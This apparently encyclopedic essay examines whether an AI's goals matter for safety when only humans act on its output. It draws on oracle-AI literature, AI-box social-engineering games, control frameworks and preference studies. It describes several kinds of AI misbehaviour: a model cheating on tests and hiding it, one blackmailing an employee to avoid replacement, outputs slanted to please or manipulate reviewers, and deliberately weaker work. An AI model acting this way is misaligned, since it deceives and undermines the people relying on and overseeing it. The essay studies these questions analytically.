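# Whether an AI's own goals matter for safety when only humans act on its output

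## The claim that an AI's goals are irrelevant if it cannot act

Some people hold that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's goals do not matter for safety if it can only produce output and humans decide what to do with it. Others hold that the goals shape the output, which in turn shapes what the humans do. Suppose a hospital asks a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, for treatment plans. The model has no connection to the pharmacy or the infusion pumps. A doctor types in the details of a case, reads the plan, and then follows it, changes it or ignores it. The two sides would disagree about whether the model's goals could affect the patients.

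An AI's goal, as the term is used here, is a result that its outputs tend to bring about across varied circumstances because some process has selected the outputs for producing that result. An AI can have a goal in this sense without feelings or consciousness. Suppose a hospital can choose between two models that write treatment plans. One model's plans tend to lead to recovery, while the other's tend to lead to high ratings from the doctors who read them. For most patients the two models would produce the same plan, since doctors like plans that work. They would differ when a doctor already leans towards a slightly worse treatment, because the ratings model would recommend the treatment the doctor prefers.

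Someone who thinks the difference is harmless can point out that the doctor is trained, answers for the result and is free to refuse. A critic can reply that the hospital wanted the model because doctors cannot always tell which plan is best unaided, so they may also fail to spot one that is slightly off.

### The argument in four premises

The irrelevance claim is the claim that an AI's goals make no difference to safety if humans carry out every action. Written out as an argument, it needs four premises:

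1. The system affects the world only through its output.
2. Output has effects only if a person acts on it.
3. People reject output that would serve the system's goals against their own.
4. The arrangement lasts.

If all four hold, nothing happens that serves the system's goals at people's expense, whatever those goals are.

Premises 1 and 2 together describe human mediation, the arrangement in which an AI's output affects the world only if a person decides to act on it. They put a person on every path from the model to the patient, which is a real constraint, but they don't show that the AI's goals are irrelevant. A swindler's letter also does nothing until somebody acts on it, and that doesn't make the swindler's aims harmless. The argument needs the person to work as a filter, and that assumption appears only in premise 3. Premise 4 is needed because the hospital could decide next year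 to let the software send its prescriptions straight to the pharmacy.

Premise 3 as stated also has a gap, because people can reject only what they see. If the model leaves the best treatment out of its plan, the doctor has to notice that it is missing, since there is no bad sentence to strike out. A defender of the argument has to read the premise broadly enough to cover omissions.

These premises could support either of two conclusions. The strong conclusion is that the AI's goals do not matter, and the weak one is that they matter less than they would if the system acted on its own. People easily confuse the two, but the hospital example shows the difference. Suppose the model writes *N* plans a year, a share *q* of them serves its goal at the patient's expense, and doctors stop a share *r* of those. The expected number of bad plans that doctors carry out is then *N* × *q* × (1 − *r*).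 With 10,000 plans, *q* at 1 percent and *r* at 99 percent, that is one bad plan a year, compared with a hundred if a machine treated patients without doctors. The weak conclusion is therefore true in this hospital, but the strong one is false because a model without that goal would have produced none of these plans, including the one that doctors carried out.

A defender can reasonably answer that one plan in ten thousand is probably below the doctors' own error rate, and that "irrelevant" in ordinary speech means "too small to bother about". But the claim then depends on the size of *r*, which varies with the kind of error doctors have to catch. A random slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, looks wrong to a trained eye. If training has selected plans for looking good to doctors, however, the bad plans will disproportionately be ones that doctors pass. A 99 percent catch rate measured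 on slips may be a poor guide to how often doctors would catch these plans.

### How training shapes a language model

Current AI systems mostly do not have goals that somebody wrote into them and that one could look up. Language models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, explains that such a network passes data through layers of connected processing nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Programmers choose the data and the measure of success, but the algorithm sets the weights.

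In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

Both stages select outputs, so both could give a model goals in the sense above without anyone intending it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do. According to the paper, a model that learns to imitate human writing "plausibly" picks up human drives, and training on feedback then rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them. The second claim is closer to a description of the method, since an evaluator's approval is an effect on the evaluator. Training only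 on doctors' ratings would therefore produce roughly the imagined hospital model that aims at high ratings.

Alignment usually means the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) remarked that the word now covers a very broad set of questions about shaping the behaviour and values of AI systems for society's benefit. He set most of them aside to talk about AIs that might violently disempower humanity. A definition by Bengio and colleagues is more useful for assessing the irrelevance claim. They call a system misaligned if its outputs "systematically steer decisions" towards outcomes that its developers and users do not intend. A system can meet this definition without acting itself. For example, a program that only prints treatment plans can steer a doctor's decisions in this way.

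### Oracles, tools and agents

The dispute uses three terms for kinds of AI. An oracle can affect the world only by answering questions. Holden Karnofsky used "tool AI" for a system that works out and displays options but is not itself trying to achieve anything, a description that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky soon disputed. An agent takes actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or using websites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, and reports that they have become much more capable.

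A system is an oracle because of its channel to the world, and a tool AI because it has no goal. The hospital's ratings model, for example, is an oracle that has a goal. A tool AI's goals cannot matter, since it has none. The irrelevance claim is the stronger claim that an oracle is safe even if it has bad goals. It gets some of its appeal from people confusing oracles with tool AIs.

The oracle was first proposed as a way to make superintelligence safe, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the early doubts about it also concerned superintelligence. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, argued as early as 1993 that confinement was impractical. He compared it to being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over the years, he argued, you would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. The name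 "oracle" came later, and *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg gave the idea its first long examination in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), where they reviewed the available methods of controlling an AI that only answers questions. Although they wanted the proposal to work, they concluded only that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI, and that it was still potentially dangerous.

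Armstrong is blunter in his shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), where he calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs for two main reasons. An AI with no manipulators and no factory has far fewer ways to do harm, and people can agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, but all would accept an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong thought this made the oracle easier to specify by many orders of magnitude, though he warned readers not to take the estimate too literally.

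The same paper denies that boxing alone makes a superintelligent AI safe. The main risk it identifies is social engineering, which means getting people to do things by exploiting their wishes and weaknesses. Armstrong cites five games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would earn ten dollars if they kept him in. In three of the games, he persuaded them to let him out. Five games with ten dollars at stake are weak evidence about how trained staff would guard a real system, but they are some evidence against the idea that people will reliably refuse when refusing is all they have to do.

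*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also considers several remedies. Limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" slows manipulation down, but the content of the answers can still push people in one direction. Another remedy is to check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has replied. A third is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie would go undetected only if they all told the same one. Armstrong wanted physical precautions in every case, but he thought that people already knew roughly how to take them and that the main room for improvement lay in the oracle's motivations. If he had accepted that an AI's goals are irrelevant when it cannot act, he would have had no reason to look for improvements there.

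The oracle is still a reasonable idea despite these objections. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, wrote in 2019 that if superintelligence were known to be a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers rather than a general-purpose agent. One can agree with him without concluding that an AI's goals are irrelevant if it cannot act.

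### The unplugging argument

Today's sceptics about AI risk mostly point to AI's physical dependence on humans. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, a newsletter essay from late November, SE Gyges (2026) argues that current AI needs a lot of electricity, hardware and maintenance, all of which humans supply more or less around the clock. Gyges adds that if they become unhappy with a system, they turn it off. The essay says someone should be "a little worried" once an AI can get its own electricity, parts and guarded warehouse, but Gyges thinks nobody is close to building such an AI.

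This is hard to fault as a point about physical dependence, and it supports premise 4. An oracle that people can switch off cannot end the arrangement by force. But people can also end the arrangement themselves, as when the hospital connects the model to the pharmacy to save an hour a day, and a power switch would not prevent that. Armstrong had raised the related problem that an oracle might become so important to the economy or to society that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did.

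The switch also supports premise 3 less than it appears to. People turn a system off when they see a reason to. In the hospital, doctors would have to notice that the plans were drifting, but they are happiest with the ratings model's plans. Gyges's threshold has the same limitation. A system would need its own warehouse to operate without people, but one that works through people can rely on them for electricity.

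SE Gyges also argues in the essay that unsupervised systems are the real problem, and that the remedy is to make people watch what they are doing, as society already does with airlines, banks and pharmacists. This gives premise 3 some support, provided the people watching can recognise what they are looking for. Gyges also says that AI mostly does what people tell it to do, and gets better at working out what they want as it gets smarter. If that is right, it is good news about the AI's goals, which someone who thought those goals were irrelevant would not need.

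### Limiting options and shaping motivations

Carlsmith's February 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* distinguishes two ways of making an AI safe. "Motivation control" means shaping an AI agent's motivations in desirable ways, and "option control" means shaping its options in desirable ways. At the extreme of motivation control, people could trust the AI with nearly any option and any amount of power. At the extreme of option control, the AI's options would be so tightly restricted that it would be safe even with arbitrarily bad motivations.

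The irrelevance claim is at that second extreme. On this view, human mediation provides such complete option control that motivation control adds nothing to safety.

Carlsmith thinks the field has focused too much on the extremes. He compares an AI's best option for going "rogue", or seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, with its best option for behaving. The comparison depends on how the AI, given its motivations, weighs the benefits of success, the chance of success, the actions required and the consequences of failure. For example, an employee might consider stealing from her company by hacking the payment system. Better security lowers her chance of success, and a dislike of stealing makes the plan unattractive. Societies likewise make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong, and Carlsmith holds that both affect the crime rate.

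In these terms, human mediation removes many options, since the hospital's model cannot change a dose by itself, but the model still chooses what to output. How much that choice matters depends on how strongly the output influences doctors, which is an empirical question, and the effect could be small. As long as there is some effect, the model's motivations matter because they help determine which plan the doctor sees. Carlsmith's framework therefore supports the weak conclusion but not the strong one. The framework also doesn't cover the whole problem, because Carlsmith built it for AIs that seek power. A model that flatters a doctor's preference for an inferior drug may not be seeking power, but the patient still gets the inferior drug.

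The case for an oracle does not have to rely on option control. Carlsmith expects that people can get a lot of useful mental work from systems that do not plan coherently or do not aim at effects in the real world. Bengio and colleagues want to build such a system deliberately. They describe earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they propose to train a predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. They call such a predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no preference about the outcomes its predictions bring about. If they succeed, the hospital could stop worrying about its model's goals because of how the developers trained it, and the doctors' freedom to refuse would be a second safeguard.

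## What it means for an AI to have goals of its own

Anyone who wants to train a model without preferences, as Bengio and colleagues do, needs a way to tell whether a system has any. Three of the accounts philosophers have given of wanting lead to different conclusions about whether a system that cannot act wants anything.

### Three accounts of having a goal

On the most common account, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* introduces this account with a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe: "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." Someone can have the disposition without trying, as when Janet craves a mango but has none in the house and can't be bothered to go shopping. Writing an answer is also something a system does, so a disposition to write whatever gets a doctor to prescribe a certain drug would count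 as a goal. If acting meant only moving things in the world, an AI whose output only humans act on would have no goals, and the claim that its goals are irrelevant to safety would be true by definition.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, held that a thing has certain beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. Someone who has never seen a chess program's code, for example, can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. On this view, whether the hospital's model aims at high ratings or at recovery is an empirical question. An investigator could look at cases where the two aims lead to different treatment plans and check which aim better predicts the model's plans.

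On a third account, a goal is a state inside the system that selects outputs by their expected results. The system estimates what would follow from each output *y* it could produce, and chooses the one with the highest value of E[*U*(*w*) | *y*]. Here *w* is how the world turns out, *U* is how highly the system ranks that, and E is the average over what might happen. A system can select outputs this way without a body or an internet connection. If a doctor reads *y*, then *w* includes what the doctor does next.

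### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined a race of creatures that challenge the dispositional account. The Weather Watchers are intelligent, have feelings and care a great deal about the local weather. They are rooted to the ground and cannot behave in any way, so nobody else could observe an effect of their thoughts or feelings. A Watcher can hope for rain all its life without being disposed to do anything about it.

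If that story makes sense, wanting cannot simply be a disposition to act. Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story does show this. One could reply that a Watcher *would* make it rain if it were able to. Tony Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that this makes dispositions too easy to attribute, because anyone who wants something would bring it about if they could. Dennett's account has trouble too, since a Watcher has no behaviour to predict. The internal account does a little better, because a Watcher can rank rain above sunshine even though it has no outputs for that ranking to select.

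Strawson also tied wanting to the felt experience of liking and disliking, though Roughley found little argument for this link. Anyone who accepts the link and thinks language models feel nothing should conclude that the models want nothing.

Whatever the right theory of their desires, the Watchers are harmless because they cannot act on what they want. Even if every Watcher wanted hail to fall on the nearest village, that desire would cause no damage. The claim that goals are irrelevant to safety is therefore true of the Watchers.

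Suppose one of the Watchers can speak, and the villagers, who own a small plane for seeding clouds, ask it each morning whether rain is coming. They fly when it says "dry" and save the fuel when it says "rain". This Watcher wants as much rain as possible. When it knows a storm is coming, it can say "dry", the villagers will seed the clouds, and the lower fields may flood. A Watcher with the same voice and knowledge that loved sunshine would say "rain" during a drought, the villagers wouldn't fly, and the crops would wither.

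The Watcher still cannot touch a cloud, and it wants what it wanted before, but its desire can now affect the weather through what it says and how the villagers respond. However, a scrupulously honest Watcher may want rain and still describe the sky accurately, and villagers who can read the clouds themselves will ignore a false forecast. The Watcher's desire can therefore do harm only if it changes what the Watcher says and people act differently as a result.

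### Google Maps and the blender

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that software can give excellent advice without wanting anything. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about superintelligence, and the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example is Google Maps, which, as he understands it, scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky points out that any set of actions, including the program's, can be described as maximising a "utility function", a numerical score for outcomes. But no such function drives the program, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

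Karnofsky's tool AI calculates which action would maximise some parameter *P* and summarises the calculation for the user. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Since neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make *P* large, Karnofsky calls it a category error to say that the tool wants something. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he sees no reason to expect its summary to be deceptive.

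Stuart Armstrong soon answered, in *Tools versus agents*, that the summary is nearly the whole problem. Real plans are long and technical, so people would judge them mostly by how the AI describes them. Somebody has to define what makes a description good. If a good description is one that people will later agree was good, a terrible plan with an attractive description can rank first.

Whether Karnofsky or Armstrong is right about a given system depends on how the system chooses what to display. In an imaginary example, the motorway takes 30 minutes and the coast road 34, and the driver takes the coast road unless the route planner shows it as at least five minutes slower. A planner that reports its calculation displays 30 and 34, and the driver's trip takes 34 minutes. A planner that chooses whichever display leads to the shortest trip shows 30 and 40, and the trip takes 30 minutes. Both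 planners score routes by travel time and neither controls the car, but only the second displays false times when they shorten the trip. A commenter under Armstrong's post made the same distinction between correctly reporting the plans that score highest on *P* and producing output that maximises *P*.

Karnofsky's argument works when programmers can separate the calculating step from the acting step, and he allowed that some "black box" routes to powerful AI might have no tool mode. His argument doesn't apply well to language models, because programmers write neither step. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that engineers can't get docile tools simply by wanting them, since AIs are "grown, not crafted". One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated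 on programming problems by returning the values that the tests expected and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. This is decent evidence that training can select for passing the test instead of solving the problem, but weaker evidence for the supplement's broader claim that AIs tend to get more driven as they get more effective.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Soares proposes a sense of "wanting" that doesn't depend on inner life. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

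By this standard, even Google Maps counts as wanting something, to a slight degree, because it gives a driver who misses a turn a new route to the same destination. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a forum discussion, described the program's goal as arranging pixels to represent the shortest route, with complete indifference to everything else. Karnofsky and Soares therefore disagree less about existing route planners than their vocabulary suggests. A more useful question is which obstacles a system gets around. An ordinary route planner gets around closed roads, while the lying planner also gets around the driver's preference for the coast. That is more worrying when only humans act on the output, because the driver's judgement was supposed to be the safeguard.

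Soares also claims that doing well at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same, because long projects keep going wrong and only something that keeps returning to its target will finish them. He adds that this target may differ from the one the developers trained for, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for passing on their genes.

Readers of the post raised a good objection to the first claim. A model that produces excellent plans for whatever people ask about has a skill, but the person asking supplies the goal. Designing a power station would take a lot of skill, but it wouldn't show that the model has the goal of building one. To find a goal of the model's own, one has to look for something that stays the same when the requests change.

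### Plot extenders

Some people doubt that AIs have goals of their own. In their October 2026 essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra argue that language models are "plot extenders". On their account, a model continues a story begun in its context, following patterns in human language, and cannot step back to judge whether the story has become absurd. People can do this, which is how they make a plan their own. Archer and Suhendra think the incidents that have made people afraid of rogue AI, such as a model blackmailing an employee to avoid replacement, show the limits of the models' intelligence. They still think that AI is risky.

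Suppose a hospital's model picks up from its context that this is a story about a drug company's clever salesman, and continues the story by writing a persuasive case for the wrong drug. Once the doctor reads it, it makes no difference to the patient that the model never took responsibility for the sale. The plot-extender view may still be right about what it takes to own a plan. It also affects where to look for problems, because if it is correct, a model's goals change with its context, and a model that behaves well in one conversation may not in another.

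Surveys of expert opinion do little to settle the dispute. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds and showed them each other's reasons between rounds. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practice continues. But that category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so an expert who thinks AI has no goals could still give a high estimate.

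Anecdotes don't settle whether an AI has goals of its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?* cites a model that thought up a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter calls the historian Yuval Noah Harari's popular retelling of the episode "wildly misleading" and argues that such tales reveal more about people than about language models. Experiments that put a model through thousands of choices are more informative.

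### Do models have stable preferences?

The study that started the current argument is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed pairs of these to 23 language models and made each model answer "A" or "B". To the answers they fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

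P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the choice is a coin toss. If they are one apart and the variances add up to one, *x* wins 84 percent of the time.

A good fit means that a single ranking explains the choices, and the fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would form cycles in 25 percent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity with a linear formula. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

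Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, though asking the model directly may produce a denial of any such preference.

However, answering "A" or "B" about a hypothetical parrot has no consequences for a model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of office work. More capable models again made more coherent choices, and the models largely agreed on which questions they preferred to answer. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose, which lets them set aside whether the models are conscious.

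The study's most relevant finding is that all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The penalty was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise comparable one about one time in seven. The models were choosing which question to answer, so this does not show that they would slant an answer they had to give, though a hospital might reasonably wonder whether they would.

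Critics have challenged this coherence in two ways. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences carry over to slightly different cases. A model that prefers *A* to *B* should, with few exceptions, also prefer an improved *A* to *B*. They wrote 100 sets of seven versions of a statement, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 fixed statements. A series of comparisons passed if the win rate never fell as the versions became more attractive. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 58.6 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often, at 54.1 and 74.3 percent, so coherence did not simply increase with model size.

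The test is strict, since one small dip from 50 to 48 percent fails a whole series, but the result still counts against the idea that these models apply one consistent set of values across cases. Sensitivity to the order of the options, a more basic problem, also counts against it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a sooner and a later reward, and several model families often changed their answer when the two options swapped places. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which removes the bias but makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between the options.

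Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accept that models rank outcomes coherently but doubt that these rankings motivate them. Their fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back for testing. They then had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and told each model that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could write better and the judges could tell.

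This is strong evidence against reading every ranking as a motive. But another of Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons points the other way. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries beat neutral ones only 40.5 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Training had probably taught the models to avoid this kind of harm. So the models sometimes wrote worse because of what would happen if they wrote well. Most people would approve of that motive, but the same mechanism could serve a worse one, and a reader could easily have mistaken one of these texts for the model's best work.

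A model's description of its own goals is a poor guide to what they are. According to *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from a model's choices describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own description did (0.24). These self-descriptions seem to reflect a general theory of how AIs behave and to contain little information specific to the model giving them.

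*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows that the task choices of two models can be predicted from their internal activity, but the preferences behind those choices may belong to the persona a model adopts, and change with it, rather than to the model itself. That would fit Archer and Suhendra's account, in which plot extenders take their aims from the plot.

Together, the studies suggest that current models have tendencies stable enough to predict many of their choices, and that these tendencies sometimes affect the quality of their work. Nobody has shown that one ranking governs everything they write.

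### The notion that the safety question needs

A tendency that modest is enough to matter for safety. Suppose the village replaces the Watcher with a parrot whose previous owners fed it whenever its squawk led to heavy rain. The parrot has learned to say "dry" on exactly the mornings when doing so sends up the plane. The fields flood even though the parrot has no idea what rain is.

The irrelevance claim therefore has to account for output that some process has selected for a result that depends on what people do. The selection can happen while the system answers, as in the internal account, or during training, as with the parrot. More can go wrong in the first case, because a system that predicts its reader's reaction can invent a new way of getting what it aims at, while one that has only picked up habits will repeat what worked before. To test for either kind using Dennett's approach,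 we can assume an aim, work out what the system would say in cases where that aim differs from the user's, and check whether it says it.

Whether an AI is conscious doesn't matter to this safety question. A doctor who reads a plan written by an AI responds to the words, and the same words have the same effect whether or not the AI felt anything while writing them. Consciousness might matter a great deal for how people ought to treat the AI.

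For a similar reason, a goal's origin doesn't affect whether it counts as the model's "own". For safety, a goal is the model's own if the person relying on the output did not ask for it. A programmer may have written it in, the model may have absorbed it from human text or from a persona, or training may have instilled a habit of seeking reward, but the patient gets the same drug in each case. A hospital that wants to fix the problem does need to know the origin, since rewriting a prompt is much easier than retraining a model.

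This standard is easy to meet, and the findings about incoherence don't show that current models fail to meet it. A model whose preferences shift with the wording of a question will probably be bad at pursuing a secret plan for months. But it can still lean towards the answer the doctor wants to hear whenever a doctor asks it something, because that doesn't require a plan.

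## What it means for a human to stand between output and action

A model biased towards what a doctor wants to hear does no harm until the doctor prescribes something. How well the doctor's role protects the patient depends on what the doctor does between reading the output and writing the prescription.

### From output to effect

Human mediation has five steps: output, belief, decision, act and effect. For example, a model writes that a patient should start drug A. A doctor comes to believe that drug A is best, decides to prescribe it and signs the prescription, and the patient gets better or doesn't.

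The model directly controls only the output, but not every later step offers protection. Signing follows deciding almost automatically, and the drug has the same effect whoever recommended it. The doctor can therefore stop a bad plan only while forming her belief or making her decision. If she believes a false claim about drug A, she will still prescribe the wrong drug even if she reasons flawlessly from that claim.

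To filter reliably, she has to read and understand the plan. She needs some information that didn't come from the model, because otherwise she has nothing independent to check the plan against. She has to know what else she could prescribe, or she won't notice that the best option is missing. She also has to be able to refuse the plan without too much trouble, which is doubtful if she has forty patients waiting and a manager who demands a written explanation whenever she departs from the software's advice.

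If these five conditions were independent and she met each in 80 percent of cases, she would meet all five in only 33 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because the failures tend to occur together. A doctor who is too rushed to read the plan is also too rushed to look up alternatives.

People who refuse any plan that looks unusual can block some bad plans without understanding them. But they will also reject unusual plans that are good, which are much of the reason for asking a capable system.

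### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

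In their model, a boss chooses among projects that look identical until someone investigates, and some are so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and her adviser finds out with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her favourite. If only he knows, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because choosing for herself would be a guess. If neither knows, she picks no project. The boss formally makes every decision, but the adviser in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. With *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9, he decides in 81 percent of cases, she decides in 10 percent, and there is no project in the other 9 percent.

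How much this costs her depends on how far their aims agree. Let *B* be the value to her of her own favourite project, and α the fraction of *B* that she gets on average from the adviser's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

With the same numbers, she gets 0.91*B* if their aims agree perfectly (α = 1) and about 0.51*B* if α is one half. The adviser's aims stop mattering only if the boss always knows the answer herself (*E* = 1) or the adviser never does (*e* = 0), and in either case she has no use for an adviser. This is a serious problem for the claim that an AI's goals are irrelevant when only humans act, because people consult an AI when they don't already know the answer. The formula also supports the weaker claim that mediation helps, since every increase in *E* reduces the share of cases in which α matters.

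The boss chooses how hard to investigate, and Aghion and Tirole show that she stops when

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*),

where *g*′(*E*) is the cost of a little more checking. The left side is what she gains by knowing for herself instead of relying on the adviser. It shrinks as the adviser becomes more knowledgeable or more trustworthy, so she checks less. Suppose, for illustration, that checking costs *cE*²/2, with *B*/*c* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.9. She then investigates successfully 27.5 percent of the time if α is 0.5, and 9.5 percent of the time if α is 0.9.

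Checking less is sensible if α is 0.9, but if α only looks like 0.9 and is actually 0.5, she checks about a third as often as she should. The hospital model selected in training for high ratings from doctors is likely to cause this mistake, because training favored plans that make doctors trust it.

People also check less when they have too many decisions to make or when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept what they are given if they wait for the documents before getting involved. In their model, a subordinate puts in less effort when his boss often overrules him. This drawback of checking probably doesn't carry over to AI, because there is no obvious reason why a trained language model would write worse plans if the doctor reads them carefully.

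The right to refuse has some value even for a boss who knows nothing. If one of the projects would harm her, and the adviser can prove what each project does, she can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Likewise, a doctor who knows little about a new drug can demand evidence that it is safe with the patient's other medicines. This protects the patient from the worst drugs but doesn't ensure that the patient gets the best one, and it works only for answers that the doctor can check without trusting their source.

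### Persuading as something a speaker does

A defender of the irrelevance claim might say that "in effect decides" is a figure of speech, because the doctor prescribes and the model only produces words.

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* that the line between saying and doing is much less clear than it looks. A man who says "Shoot her!" utters words with a certain meaning, and in uttering them he urges or orders someone to shoot. If the listener does it, the man has also persuaded the listener by saying those words. Austin called persuading a perlocutionary act. It is something the speaker does, even though it succeeds only through what happens in another person.

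Stating a fact or asking a question can have the same kind of effect. In one of Austin's examples, someone deters a person from doing something by telling them, perhaps guilelessly, what would follow. In another, someone convinces a man that a woman is an adulteress by asking whether it wasn't her handkerchief in another man's bedroom. A model that was forbidden to give orders and allowed only to state facts and ask questions could therefore still influence a decision.

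Austin also thought that a judge who heard exactly what someone said should be able to tell whether it was a warning or an order, but not what effect it had. Similarly, a hospital auditing its model can't tell from the logs alone whether the model shifts prescribing towards one drug. It has to look at the prescriptions too.

Austin's account gives the defender some support. He thought there was a natural break between a speech act and its consequences, which ordinary physical actions lack. Words influence people through the conventions of language, and he considered this a fundamentally different kind of causing from physical pressure. A listener can hear an argument and remain unmoved. But Austin added that influence between people was probably the original sense of "cause". The break gives the doctor a chance to stop a bad plan, and whether she does depends on the conditions above.

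### Free, deliberate and informed

One legal rule looks much more favourable to the irrelevance claim. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal chain, so that the first person isn't responsible for the result. In 2007 the House of Lords considered when someone who supplies an illegal drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes it and dies, and answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." By that standard, a trained doctor who freely signs a prescription seems to break the chain between the model and the patient, provided her decision was informed.

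English judges have recently disagreed about what a person has to know for a decision to be informed. Peter Farquhar died in 2015, probably from a mixture of whisky and a sedative, and a jury convicted Benjamin Field of his murder. The prosecution argued that Farquhar's decision to drink wasn't informed, because he didn't know that the man giving him whisky intended him to die. Judges accepted this argument in 2021, as the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) recounts. They compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who goes into the water because a friend has falsely promised to rescue him.

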